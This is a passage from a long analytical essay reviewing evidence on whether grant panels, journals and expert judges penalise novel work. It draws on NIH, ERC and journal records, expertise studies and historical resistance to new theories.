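Nobody seems to have replicated the novelty result from the medical school. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson set out to test only the effect of expertise, and Gallo and Schmaling held novelty constant.

A direct replication would use new proposals, but again assign reviewers at random and hide the authors' names. The researchers should choose the measure of novelty and the controls before seeing any scores, because the original estimate depends heavily on both. They would also need more proposals, and adding reviewers would not be a substitute. If the true penalty is 0.24 points per standard deviation of novelty, as in the 2012 analysis, a simple comparison without controls would need about 280 proposals for an 80% chance of detecting it, while 150 would give only a slightly better than even chance.

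Even a successful replication wouldn't show whether the penalty is a bias, since the novel proposals might be worse in that study too. Researchers could test for bias more directly by varying how familiar the same proposal seems. For example, half the reviewers could read a short introduction to an unusual technique a week before they see a proposal that uses it, while the other half read about something else. This would resemble the bicycle experiment, in which students rated an idea higher if they had already seen it. The introduction couldn't include evidence that the technique works, or a higher score might reflect better information.

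A funder could also support a random sample of the proposals that reviewers scored low, and follow them alongside the winners. If the novel proposals in the sample did better than the familiar ones with the same scores, reviewers had underrated novelty. The experiment would take years, and the funder would have to pay for many projects that its reviewers had advised against.

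## Records of decisions by funders and journals

Researchers have obtained records of some of the decisions funders and journals have made about novel work. These decisions affected real money and careers, and the records cover far more cases than the 150 proposals in the medical school's experiment. But nobody assigned novelty, risk or reviewers at random, so differences in the quality of the work can be mistaken for bias in how it was judged. The findings also seem to conflict, since most studies of funders find a penalty for novel or risky work, while a study of 49 journals finds that novel papers were more likely to be accepted.

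### Risk and novelty in grant decisions

The R01 is the NIH's standard research grant, and many biomedical laboratories depend on it. When an R01 runs out, the scientist can compete to renew it. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 R01 funding periods between 1980 and 2015, about 45% of which led to a renewal. Scientists don't agree on how to measure risk, so Azoulay and Greenblatt used four measures, all based on the papers each grant produced. The table shows how many percentage points the renewal rates of the safest and riskiest tenths of grants differ from the rate for the grants in between, after adjusting for differences between scientists, institutions and grants.

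| Measure | A grant counts as riskier if | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | its most and least cited papers are further apart in citations | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | later work cites one of its papers but ignores the sources that paper built on | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | its papers pair subjects that the scientist had not paired in the previous five years | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
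| Standing out | its papers pair subjects that nobody else funded through the same committee was proposing to pair | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

On all four measures, more than half of the gap comes from the safest grants doing unusually well. The most disruptive grants even did better than those just below them in disruption.

Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately from risk, as the share of subject pairings that first appeared in the medical literature within the previous three years. Novel grants were more likely to win renewal, by about as much as risky ones were less likely. This result is the opposite of a bias against novelty, though many people would cite the study as evidence of one.

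Research can be novel without being risky. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, they contradicted decades of medical opinion, but the idea was fairly easy to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it inflamed his stomach. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that a cautious agency with a duty to fund new ideas may favour safe kinds of novelty. Their own measure probably includes some safe novelty, because a two-year-old pairing may be a fashionable topic.

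The penalty for risk is also hard to interpret, because the researchers inferred risk from results. A grant that produced one excellent paper and one that nobody cited might have funded risky work, or some of the work might have been done badly. If the panel declined to renew the grant because of the weak paper, the panel was judging performance rather than risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge that a bold project that failed and a poor idea can look alike afterwards. This objection applies less to the pivoting result, because scientists who changed direction faced a similar penalty whether or not they had announced the change in their original proposal, which the NIH had approved.

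To find out whether the penalty was excessive, they looked at what the renewed grants produced. Patents cited the papers from riskier grants more often, which suggests that risky projects had to meet a higher standard. For extreme outcomes, however, the result reversed after they controlled for the grant's productivity before renewal. This outcome test also compares all renewed grants instead of the borderline ones, so it has the same weakness as the simple comparison of traffic searches.

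Azoulay and Greenblatt also argue that a funder should tolerate more risk in unfamiliar areas, where it has more to learn. But the penalty for risk grew with novelty on two measures, pivoting and standing out, and showed no clear change on the other two. In a revised summary, they say only that the penalty "tends to be sharper" for more novel research.

The European Research Council (ERC) began in 2007 with an explicit mission to support "high risk/high gain" research. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, studied 10,036 applications from the ERC's first seven years. They couldn't read the proposals, so they looked at what each applicant had published in the previous five years. About 14% of applicants had at least one paper in the most novel 1% of its field. The study treated a paper as novel if it cited journals that had little in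 common and that no earlier paper had cited together.

In the raw figures, these applicants did about as well as anyone else. A penalty appeared only after the researchers controlled for other differences. Suppose an applicant with no highly novel paper and no highly cited one has a 10% chance of a grant. The estimates then imply the following chances for otherwise similar applicants:

| | No highly novel paper | Highly novel paper |
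|---|---|---|
| No highly cited paper | 10% | 7% |
| Highly cited paper | 20% | 15% |

There is a good case for using controls here, although it is reasonable to worry about a penalty that depends on them. Someone who has published 60 papers is more likely to have written at least one very novel paper than someone who has published six, and prolific applicants also win more grants. A researcher who didn't control for the number of papers would partly be measuring the advantage of publishing a lot.

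Veugelers and colleagues emphasise that early-career applicants suffered more. The evidence for this is thin because the two estimates, −0.21 for early-career and −0.17 for established scientists, differ by less than their margins of error. When Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) published the study in a journal, they replaced "risky" in the title with "novel", which more accurately describes what they measured.

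Panels were told not to avoid risk, but they were free to decide whom to fund. One panel member advised applicants not to be fooled by the motto and to remember feasibility.

Reviews of the literature can make the case against funders look stronger than it is. In *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018) assessed 105 papers. They write in the abstract that the strongest evidence about the effectiveness of peer review points to a bias against innovative research. But in their table they rate that evidence as "suggestive", which they define as not enough for a clear conclusion. They give a higher rating to the evidence that reviewers disagree with one another. Their main source for lower scores appears to be the medical school's experiment, so counting the review and the experiment as two findings may count the same one twice.

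### Novel papers at journals

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) obtained a record of rejections, which most studies of publishing lack. They analysed 20,538 papers submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* between 2013 and 2018, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals in 2018. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list included unusual combinations of journals, and as conventional if most of its combinations were common. A paper can be both, for example if it applies one unexpected method to a standard problem.

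The journals accepted papers in the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than papers in the least novel fifth (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.6), a substantial advantage given the average acceptance rate of 32%. Conventionality helped much more, giving the most conventional fifth a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional. On the whole, the journals seem to have favored papers that were both novel and conventional, which resembles the preference for moderate novelty in the laboratory studies. *Cell* was an exception, since its editors were less likely to send highly conventional papers to reviewers.

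Journals were also less likely to accept papers that cited a wide range of journals for their length. Guthrie and colleagues report that, among 18,476 Australian grant applications, the more interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to be funded. Breadth can therefore reduce a work's chances even where novelty improves them.

Novel papers may still end up in less prestigious journals. Wang and colleagues examined more than 660,000 articles published in 2001, 89% of which cited no new combination of journals. They compared this 89% with the most novel 1% in each field. The most novel papers appeared in journals with an impact factor (the average number of citations a journal's recent papers receive) about 17% lower than that of otherwise similar papers. Without controls, their journals had a higher average impact factor. The 17% gap doesn't necessarily conflict with the acceptance figures,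 because Wang and colleagues didn't know where the papers were first submitted. Leading journals might have rejected them, or the researchers might have expected rejection and chosen less prestigious journals.

Later citations show why a judge might miss the value of a novel paper. After 15 years, the most novel papers had 57% higher odds than ordinary ones of being among the most cited 1% in their field. But they were also more likely to be among the least cited tenth, and the spread of their citations was 18% wider. Over the first two years, they were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited, and they became more likely only when at least four years of citations were counted.

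Novel papers had 95% higher odds than ordinary papers of being in the top 1% by citations from other fields, but no better odds of being in the top 1% by citations from their own field. Wang and colleagues think this is consistent with resistance from scientists in the home field who hold established ideas. Another explanation, which doesn't involve bias, is that a paper combining two fields is useful to both, so it attracts more outside readers than a paper that stays within one. Either way, a panel of specialists in the home field is poorly placed to see the paper's appeal.

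The citation figures may slightly overstate how often novel work is cited, because Wang and colleagues counted a new combination only if somebody used it again within three years. This rule excludes accidental combinations, but it also excludes ideas that nobody took up. Wang and colleagues report checking how much such choices affected their main results.

### Judging plans and finished work

The most persuasive explanation for the conflict is that funders judge plans while journals judge finished work. A reviewer of a proposal has to guess whether an unfamiliar method will work. By the time a paper reaches a journal, the results are known, and many failed projects never become papers. Teplitskiy told the University of Michigan School of Information that novel ideas may still be at a disadvantage at earlier stages, when people are less certain that the ideas will work.

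Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom in which unbiased judges reject novel plans but welcome novel papers. Scientists in the model value research that changes their minds. A result can change their minds a lot only if they doubted it beforehand, and that doubt makes the plan seem unlikely to succeed.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let $p$ be a reviewer's estimate of the chance that a hypothesis is true, and suppose that an experiment would settle the matter. If the experiment confirms the hypothesis, the reviewer's belief rises from $p$ to 1, a change of $1-p$. If it refutes the hypothesis, the belief falls from $p$ to 0, a change of $p$. Before the experiment, the expected change is

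$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

Suppose a reviewer gives one hypothesis a 50% chance of being true and a bolder one 5%. A finished paper confirming the first changes the reviewer's belief by 0.5, and one confirming the second changes it by 0.95, so a journal reviewer should prefer the bold paper. When the same person reviews grant proposals to test the two hypotheses, the expected change is 0.5 for the first and only 0.095 for the second, so the bold plan looks less than a fifth as valuable.

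In this example, the grant reviewer's low score is a rational discount if 5% is a good estimate of the chance that the hypothesis is true. If bold hypotheses of this kind are true 20% of the time, the expected change is about 0.23, more than twice the reviewer's estimate.

The NIH renewals are a partial test of the explanation, because a renewal panel sees several years of results as well as a plan for further work. Azoulay and Greenblatt's measure of novelty was similar to the one in the medical school's experiment, where reviewers saw only ideas and novelty seemed to lower the score. At renewal, novelty was associated with success, as the explanation predicts.

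One would also expect this result if the first round of review were biased. If novel proposals have to be better than others to win their first grant, those that win one will tend to do well later. The renewal data can't separate the two possibilities, because they contain no proposals that failed in the first round.

The ERC evidence fits less well. In the first stage, each panel had 100 to 200 applications to get through, and its members read a short proposal and CV for each. They probably relied heavily on past publications, which are finished work. Yet applicants with a highly novel paper were at a similar disadvantage in both stages. Citations to novel papers tend to come late, so an applicant's recent novel work may not yet have looked impressive, which may explain the disadvantage. Veugelers and colleagues controlled for whether an applicant had a paper among the most cited 1%, but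 not for the prestige of the journals. A hurried panel member who looked up journal names might have marked down scientists with novel papers without noticing that their work was novel.

So finished work is easier to judge mainly when the judge has time to examine the results. People who rate AI outputs usually see finished work too, but a rater choosing between two answers in a few seconds may be more like an ERC panel member skimming a CV than a reviewer reading a paper for *Cell*.

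### Editors and reviewers

Editors favored novelty more than reviewers did. Teplitskiy and colleagues followed papers through three stages and compared the most novel fifth with the least novel fifth at each. They did not have reviewers' recommendations from *Cell Reports*, so the figures for the last two stages exclude that journal.

| Stage | All available journals | *Cell* only |
|---|---|---|
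| Editors send the paper to reviewers | +5.6 points | +14.5 points |
| Reviewers recommend against rejection | No clear difference | No clear preference |
| Editors accept it, given similar reviews | +7.0 points | +18.1 points |

At the physics journals, reviewers were 5.8 percentage points more likely to recommend highly novel papers positively than less novel ones. Reviewers at the other journals were roughly neutral toward novelty. Among papers with equally enthusiastic reviews, editors were more likely to accept the novel ones.

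An editor has good reasons to do this. A paper that changes how people think makes the journal more prominent, and one that turns out to be wrong is only one of many. A reviewer gains little from either outcome. Fewer people at the NIH can act like an editor. Institutes generally fund proposals in order of score until the money runs out, although directors can make exceptions.

But editors can't explain the whole conflict. If scientists disliked novelty when reviewing, journal reviewers would have rated novel papers lower, and they didn't. This is also evidence against self-interest as the explanation, because a reviewer whose own theory is threatened has as much reason to block a paper as to block a grant.

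Reviewers were also no more divided about novel papers than about others, unlike the people who rated *Shark Tank* pitches. Perhaps specialists reading a full paper share a standard that television viewers lack. But Teplitskiy and colleagues classified each recommendation only as reject or not reject, so a reviewer who asked for major revisions and one who wanted to publish immediately counted as agreeing. A difference in spread as small as the 7% in the *Shark Tank* study would be hard to detect this way.

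The way authors describe their work may also affect agreement. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers on Academic Paper Novelty* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) covers 15,328 papers from *Nature Communications* and their published reviews. The study used a language model to find the sentences in each introduction that promoted the paper's contribution, and other software to find the reviewers' comments on novelty. Stronger promotional language was associated with more favourable comments when a paper was highly novel, as measured from its references. It was associated with disagreement among reviewers only for moderately novel papers. A plausible reason is that reviewers can see for themselves when a paper is very original or not original at all, and rely more on the authors' account when it is in between.

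This study can't show whether the journal discriminates against novelty, because it includes only papers the journal accepted. If disagreement among reviewers leads the journal to reject some novel papers, those papers are missing from the sample. The comments also come from every round of review, including rounds after the authors had revised the text to satisfy the reviewers. And authors with stronger results may promote them more, in which case the results, not the language, would explain the praise.

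### What people choose to submit

Scientists who believe that reviewers dislike novelty may submit only their most convincing novel work. That work could then succeed as often as ordinary work, or more often, even if reviewers are biased against novelty. In the journal study, reviewers rated novel and ordinary papers about equally. This looks fair if the papers were equally good, but would suggest bias if the novel ones were better.

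Citations do not clearly show which was the case. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that papers in the most novel fifth received roughly 20% more citations in their first year than those in the least novel fifth. Over five years, in a smaller set of papers, novelty was associated with fewer citations, but that result depended on which controls they used. Wang and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which novel papers gained recognition late.

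Many scientists say that funders limit what they attempt. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of people who had received Fast Grants, which were awarded quickly during the pandemic. In it, 78% said they would change their research programme significantly if funding rules didn't constrain them. Survey answers don't commit anyone to acting on them, and the evidence from scientists' behaviour is less clear. Papers by ERC applicants were as likely as the world's papers in general to be in the most novel 1%, so scientists who do novel work don't seem to have avoided applying. Veugelers and colleagues also describe studies of French and Swiss programmes in which scientists with a record of novel work were more likely than others to apply. In the Swiss programme they were then less likely than other applicants to win, and in the French programme they were no more likely to. Both programmes advertised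 for new or breakthrough work, so they may have attracted people who avoid ordinary grants.

Rejection may lead researchers to censor themselves. Early-career ERC applicants who reached the second stage and failed became less likely to publish highly novel papers over the next five years, while the winners became slightly more likely to. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the failed applicants learned what panels like, since more than a third of unsuccessful applicants for starting grants apply again. But the fall was only marginally significant, and it disappeared when the researchers counted the most novel 5% of papers instead of the most novel 1%. It could also have happened without any such lesson, if the applicants lacked the money for ambitious work.

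### Different kinds of novelty

The studies don't all measure novelty the same way. The ERC study was based on combinations of journals that had never occurred before, while the journal study included combinations that were merely rare. When Veugelers and colleagues applied a measure of rarity to their data, they identified largely different people. The correlation between having a highly novel paper on one measure and having one on the other was only 0.20.

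With the rarity measure, the ERC penalty became smaller and was no longer statistically significant in the second stage, but a penalty remained overall. The choice of measure may therefore explain part of the gap between funders and journals, but it doesn't explain all of it.

The cut-off for counting work as novel also matters. Veugelers and colleagues found a larger penalty for the most novel 1% than for the most novel 5%, and Teplitskiy and colleagues reported on the most novel 20%. A journal could accept most of that 20% and still reject the few papers that are stranger than anything its reviewers have seen. Those few are the closest to unprecedented work, and an average over the whole group would hide their rejection.

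How novel work is judged may also depend on the scientist's status. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, describe a Japanese study that compared projects funded through competitions with projects funded from universities' internal budgets. The competitively funded projects were more novel on average, but only among high-status scientists. Among lower-status scientists, they were less novel. Azoulay and Greenblatt likewise found a smaller penalty for risk among members of the US National Academy of Sciences, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate. Reviewers may trust people with long records to make strange ideas work, and so accept ideas from them that they would consider too risky from others.

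### What is missing from the records

The difficulty of tracing rejected papers could explain some of the advantage that novel papers had at journals. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured a paper's novelty from its published reference list, so they could use a rejected paper only if they found it published elsewhere. They failed to find 46% of the papers that *Cell* rejected, compared with 5% of those it accepted. From the physics journals, they could use only 6,785 of 44,350 submissions.

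Suppose a journal receives 1,000 novel and 1,000 ordinary papers and accepts 100 of each, so it has no preference. Researchers later find 60% of the rejected ordinary papers but only 48% of the rejected novel ones, because novel papers are harder to publish elsewhere. Counting only the rejected papers they found, they would calculate an acceptance rate of 15.6% for ordinary papers and 18.8% for novel ones, an apparent advantage of 3.2 percentage points for novel papers. If novel papers were easier to publish elsewhere, the journal would appear to favor ordinary ones.

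Teplitskiy and colleagues checked whether papers became more novel during revision. They compared the original and published versions of 2,778 *Cell* submissions and found that novelty in the two correlated at 0.75. Novelty at submission also predicted acceptance. Revision is therefore unlikely to explain the link between novelty and acceptance, though the comparison excludes papers that were never published.

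The NIH data have a larger gap, since they contain no unsuccessful first applications. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that they therefore underestimate the penalty, because the riskiest proposals never reached the renewal stage. This is plausible, but it assumes that their other estimates are sound. They also can't tell a rejected renewal from one the scientist never requested, though they think most grant holders apply for renewal.

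No set of controls fully accounts for quality. A risky project that fails will produce fewer papers. If researchers control for the number of papers, they leave out the part of the penalty that comes from failing, and if they don't, they may mistake a reaction to poor results for a dislike of risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt ran the analysis with and without this control and found a penalty both times, although it was smaller in some cases. They also calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least as much as the measured ones to explain away the penalty. But the measured differences concern the scientist, the institution and the earlier grant, and none covers the quality of the plan for the next grant, which the panel was supposed to judge.

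Records like these also can't show what a different reviewer would have thought of the same proposal. Specialists tend to be harsher on their own field, so if an agency sends novel and ordinary proposals to different mixes of specialists and outsiders, it could create a novelty penalty or hide one.

In a paper for Brookings (2023), Azoulay asked the NIH to use its internal records of all applications to test whether the penalty also exists when scientists first apply, and proposed four randomised trials of changes to peer review. But even NIH staff could not fully test whether risky proposals divide reviewers. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, the agency keeps each proposal's average score but destroys the individual scores to protect reviewers' confidentiality.

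## Comparisons of expert and lay judges

A funder that fears it is losing good novel work could change its judges. Specialists might recognise merit that outsiders miss, but they might also be so used to their field's conventions that outsiders would treat a strange idea more fairly.

An expert can judge unfamiliar ideas more precisely than a layperson and still be biased against them. Suppose the judge in the earlier example is a layperson. The ideas had an average quality of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's impression of an unfamiliar idea had an error of 20. An expert's impression has an error of only 10, but the expert unknowingly marks every unfamiliar idea down by 11 points before estimating its quality. If both pass ideas with an estimated quality above 60, the layperson passes about 1.3% of the unfamiliar ideas and the expert about 1.4%, so they look equally hard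 on novelty. But the ideas the expert passes have an average quality of 68, compared with 61.6 for the layperson's. Removing the expert's bias would raise the share that passes to about 8%, so a funder would do better to correct this expert than to replace them with the layperson.

Whether real experts resemble this one depends on how much more they see and how much they mark down.

### Reviewers who know the applicant's work

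The best evidence that specialists are more discerning comes from *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), which studied 93,558 NIH grant applications and the committees that scored them. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. Li got around this by using the difference between permanent and temporary committee members. An average meeting had 17 permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and 13 temporary ones. The two groups had similar publication records, but permanent members had more influence, partly because each usually gave the first assessment of eight to ten applications, while a temporary member assessed one or two. Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers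 but by different numbers of permanent members. These applicants had similar records, but the reviewers who had cited them happened to be more influential in some cases than in others.

Each additional permanent member of the review panel who had cited the applicant raised the chance of a grant by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. About 0.5 points of that increase was unrelated to the application's quality and was equivalent to the effect of raising quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

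The close reviewers also knew more. Li measured an application's quality by citations to the related papers that the applicant published soon afterwards. Every 100 additional citations raised the chance of funding by 0.67 points for applicants without a close permanent member and by 1.09 points for those with one. To see which effect mattered more, Li calculated that if committees had treated close applicants like everyone else, about 2,500 decisions would have changed and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3% fewer papers and citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives the published paper's figure as about 3%. The net gain was therefore small. The abstract of the 2017 version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs.

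The reviewers in Li's study favoured work close to their own, whereas those in Boudreau and colleagues' medical school experiment gave it lower scores. Anonymity may explain part of the difference, and so may the way each study measured closeness. Boudreau and colleagues measured it by overlap in subject, which a reviewer can share with a rival, while Li used citations, and people mostly cite work they find useful.

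Li's results are discouraging for applicants whose work is far from that of every committee member, although she did not measure novelty. No one on the committee is inclined to favour such an application or especially able to judge its quality. When Li compared the same scientist's applications across different meetings, quality hardly predicted funding unless a reviewer had cited the applicant.

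Her measure of quality probably makes committees look better at judging bold projects than they are. She can apply it to rejected applications because NIH applicants often have nearly finished results when they apply. But a rejected project that needed the grant may never have been carried out. It would then have produced no papers, which makes the rejection look sound.

### Experts and disputed projects

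In a ranking experiment by Carson and colleagues, 313 scientists preferred projects that other reviewers disagreed about, the opposite of what we would expect if specialists disliked uncertainty in their own field. The scientists saw four projects at a time, each with a title and 30 scores, and could read the abstract by moving the cursor over the title. The researchers assigned the scores at random, so disagreement about a project was unrelated to its quality.

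Scientists whose own research overlapped with a project to an average degree gave the spread of its scores about a tenth as much weight as the average score. This figure rose to 16% for scientists with one standard deviation more overlap and fell to about 4% for those with one standard deviation less, who therefore relied almost entirely on the average score.

The effect of expertise seems to have depended on reading the abstracts. It was strong among the 169 scientists who said they always opened them and close to zero among the 144 who said they rarely or never did. Perhaps specialists who have read a proposal can form an opinion about who is right in a dispute over it, while outsiders have only the scores. But the scientists chose whether to read the abstracts, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

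The experts were judging other people's scores, and they favoured proposals on which those scores disagreed. Novelty sometimes causes such disagreement, but the preference is weak evidence that experts like novelty. The same specialist could give a strange proposal a low score and still, as a programme officer, want to fund one that had split a panel. The preference weakened when money was short. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists picked four projects out of ten and then learned that they could afford only three. The project they dropped tended to have drawn more disagreement than the three they kept.

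All these people had won NIH grants, so the outsiders were scientists from another part of biomedicine. Neither this study nor Li's provides evidence about laypeople.

### Forecasting what audiences will like

Justin Berg's *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (2016) compared circus professionals with laypeople, and with each other, on how well they forecast the success of new acts with the public. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, the 339 professionals came from 43 countries and included 177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs. Another 150 forecasters had no circus background. The acts were on video, and the judgments of more than 13,000 members of the public determined how well they actually did.

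Government Executive's *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn’t a Boss, but Coworkers* (2016) reports that the managers did no better than the laypeople. Creators forecast significantly better than managers when the act was somebody else's, but they were poor judges of their own acts. Roberto (2016) adds that the creators' advantage was particularly large for unconventional acts, which managers tended to undervalue.

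This is stronger evidence of a mistake than anything in the grant records, because Berg knew how the public reacted even to the acts that managers disliked. The managers' forecasts for novel acts were too low, at least as measured by popularity.

Managers and creators both know the circus well, so knowledge alone can't explain the difference between them. Berg argues that creators spend more time thinking of many ideas, which helps them see unusual ways for an act to succeed, while managers and laypeople rely too much on what has worked before. He draws the same conclusion from a laboratory experiment reported with the circus study. But people in the circus weren't randomly assigned to their jobs, so those who became creators may have been more open to odd acts from the start.

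The laypeople in Berg's study failed at predicting what other people would enjoy, a task in which any one person's guess is noisy. Because the audience was also made up of laypeople, asking enough of them what they themselves liked would have given the right answer by definition. This method wouldn't work for a grant proposal, whose value doesn't depend on whether the public enjoys it.

### When knowledge gets in the way

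The managers may have suffered from *cognitive entrenchment*. Wayne Johnson, who ran the *Shark Tank* study, told Nautilus about this idea of Erik Dane's, that people's knowledge becomes more rigid as they gain expertise. An entrenched expert sorts a new thing into an old category and then finds it a poor example of that category.

Moreau, Lehmann and Markman (2001), in *Entrenched Knowledge Structures and Consumer Response to New Products*, compared consumers who knew a lot about a type of product with novices. When a new product improved on existing ones in a familiar way, the knowledgeable consumers understood it better and liked it more than novices did. When the product worked on a different principle, they understood it less well, saw fewer net benefits and liked it less. The exception was knowledgeable consumers who also knew about a second relevant field. For example, someone who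 knows a lot about film cameras might find a digital camera easier to appreciate if they also know about computers.

An expert who sees few benefits in a radical product may be right, since early versions are often worse, but this is a weak defence of experts who also understood the product less well than novices did. The experts here were well-informed shoppers, closer to enthusiasts than to a grant panel.

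*"What Is It?" Categorization Flexibility and Consumers' Responses to Really New Products* (2001), a companion paper by the same researchers, describes how people use categories they already have to understand a really new product. Novices do this too, but they are less committed to any one category.

Entrenchment may partly be a failure to pay attention. *Prior Knowledge and Complacency in New Product Learning* (Wood and Lynch, 2002) reports three studies in which people who knew more beforehand learned less about a new product. They were capable of learning more, but took in less of the information when they first saw it. The result held when the researchers created the difference in knowledge themselves, so it doesn't simply reflect the kind of person who becomes an expert. Inattention would be easier to fix than a rigid set of categories. A funder might reduce it, for instance, just by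 asking reviewers to explain, before they score a proposal, how it differs from what they expected.

Knowing a field well doesn't seem to stop people from making new things in it. IESE Insight describes a study of battery inventors in which those who drew on their own accumulated knowledge of the field produced more influential and more novel patents. Inventing is a different task from judging, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that expertise makes people think rigidly in general. It fits better with Berg's results, in which the people who made circus acts were also better judges of other people's acts.

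The studies suggest that experts' better eye for merit outweighs their entrenchment when they know the parts that make up the new work and actually examine it. Most NIH applications are probably like this. Entrenchment is more likely to outweigh expertise when the work does a familiar job in an unfamiliar way, because experts then have a ready-made standard that is wrong for the work. Entrenchment should also be worse among people whose job is to filter, as the circus managers' was, and among people who think they already know what they are looking at. These conclusions combine studies that used different judges and tasks. None of the studies varied both the expertise of professional reviewers and the novelty of the work, and then checked who was right.

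### A field with few experts

Teresa Amabile warned in 1982 that her panel method might be hard to apply at the frontier of a field, where few people share the relevant knowledge. Phonethibsavads, Dahn and colleagues tried the method at one such frontier in *Consensual Assessment in the New Domain of E-Textiles* (2020). E-textiles are clothes and other fabric objects with electronics sewn into them, such as a cycling jacket with turn signals. Their modern form dates from the 1990s.

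The researchers randomly selected 40 of the 166 projects on an early e-textile website. The experts were three pioneers of the field, one of whom has work in the permanent collection of the Museum of Modern Art. The *quasi-experts* were four schoolteachers with about 100 hours of e-textile training and teaching. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013), in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, use this term for people with more experience than novices but no recognised standing. The novices were 19 trainee teachers. All the judges rated the projects' creativity from 1 to 5, using photographs and short descriptions.

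| Judges | Number | Reliability | Implied correlation between two judges | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 2.58 |
| Quasi-experts | 4 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 3.27 |
| Novices, random sample | 4 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 3.27 |
| All novices | 19 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 3.28 |

Even in a young field, the experts agreed with one another, and the teachers could apparently stand in for them. Panels of two experts and two teachers had an average reliability of 0.79, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.47 between an expert and a teacher, about the same as between two teachers.

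The experts scored the projects about 0.7 points lower than the other judges. Phonethibsavads and colleagues call the gap between experts and novices statistically significant, but their test of that pair gives a p-value of 0.075, and there were only three experts. Even if the gap is real, it may not be a penalty for novelty. In the discussions afterwards, the experts distinguished the first turn-signal jacket from the many later variations on it, each of which will seem original to someone who has never seen such a jacket.

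The same effect is clearer in improvised theatre. In an earlier study by Phonethibsavads, novices gave much higher marks to scenes with gimmicks, such as having audience members supply lines of dialogue. Experts, who had probably met these gimmicks in their first classes, preferred scenes with good basic technique. Laypeople can be enthusiastic about an idea because they don't know it has been used before. Replacing experts with laypeople might therefore raise the scores of work that only looks novel, without helping work that is actually novel.

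All three groups of e-textile judges gave low marks to projects whose function they couldn't identify. Some of these projects were unfinished and deserved low marks, but a rater working from a photograph can't easily tell an unfinished object from one with an unfamiliar purpose. The judges said written explanations had changed their scores. For example, the experts rated a shirt with a single light on a map of Florida above equally simple projects because its maker had explained that the light marked his home town.

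### Work that belongs to no field

Some artifacts may have no experts, because no one has made or studied anything like them. None of these studies covers that case. The NIH sorts applications among about 180 standing committees, each with its own subject, so an application has to resemble work in an existing subject to be reviewed. Even a strange circus act belongs to an established kind of performance. E-textiles were new, but all the judges had worn jackets, and each expert had worked with the materials for more than ten years. Beginners at workshops also made most of the e-textile projects, and they were seldom trying to extend the field.

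What to expect when there are no experts therefore depends on which result one extrapolates from. Li's result suggests that judges without close knowledge of the work would choose almost at random with respect to quality. The consumer studies suggest that novices might at least be free of the wrong categories, and that people who know two or three neighbouring fields would be the best substitutes for experts. The results from the e-textile judges suggest that everyone would mark the work down for not making sense. Both the novices and the teachers admitted that at times they hadn't known what they were judging. The teachers said their confidence grew with experience, but nobody checked whether their judgment improved as well.

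## Historical studies of resistance to new scientific theories

Judges who reject unfamiliar work may change their minds when better evidence arrives, or a field may have to wait for new judges. The physicist Max Planck took the second view. In his *Scientific Autobiography*, he wrote that "a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. People usually shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time" and call it Planck's principle.

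Thomas Kuhn quoted Planck's remark in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and argued that proof alone can't force a scientist to switch theoretical frameworks. He didn't consider the holdouts bad scientists, because they trust the old framework to solve its remaining puzzles eventually, and he thought the detailed work that makes up most of science depends on that trust. Sobchuk and Beheim point out in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (2025) that Kuhn relied on anecdotes and assumed that Planck was right.

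People now cite Planck's remark for three claims: that older scientists resist new theories more than younger ones, that powerful scientists keep newcomers out of their fields, and that resistance is irrational. Any of these could be true without the others. A powerful scientist of 45 might deter rivals, and a scientist of 70 might have good reasons for doubting a new theory.

### Age and acceptance

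David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the claim about age in 1978 by looking at how British scientists responded to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. They tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities. Among the scientists who accepted evolution by 1869, age made no difference to how quickly they did so. But Peter Messeri, who reviewed the study ten years later, reported that the minority who still had not accepted evolution after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than those who had. Hektoen's summary that age had no influence on acceptance is therefore slightly too strong.

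Even with a ten-year gap between the two groups, age may explain little about who accepted evolution. If a fifth of the scientists held out and ages within each group had a standard deviation of 13 years, age would account for only about 9% of the variation in acceptance.

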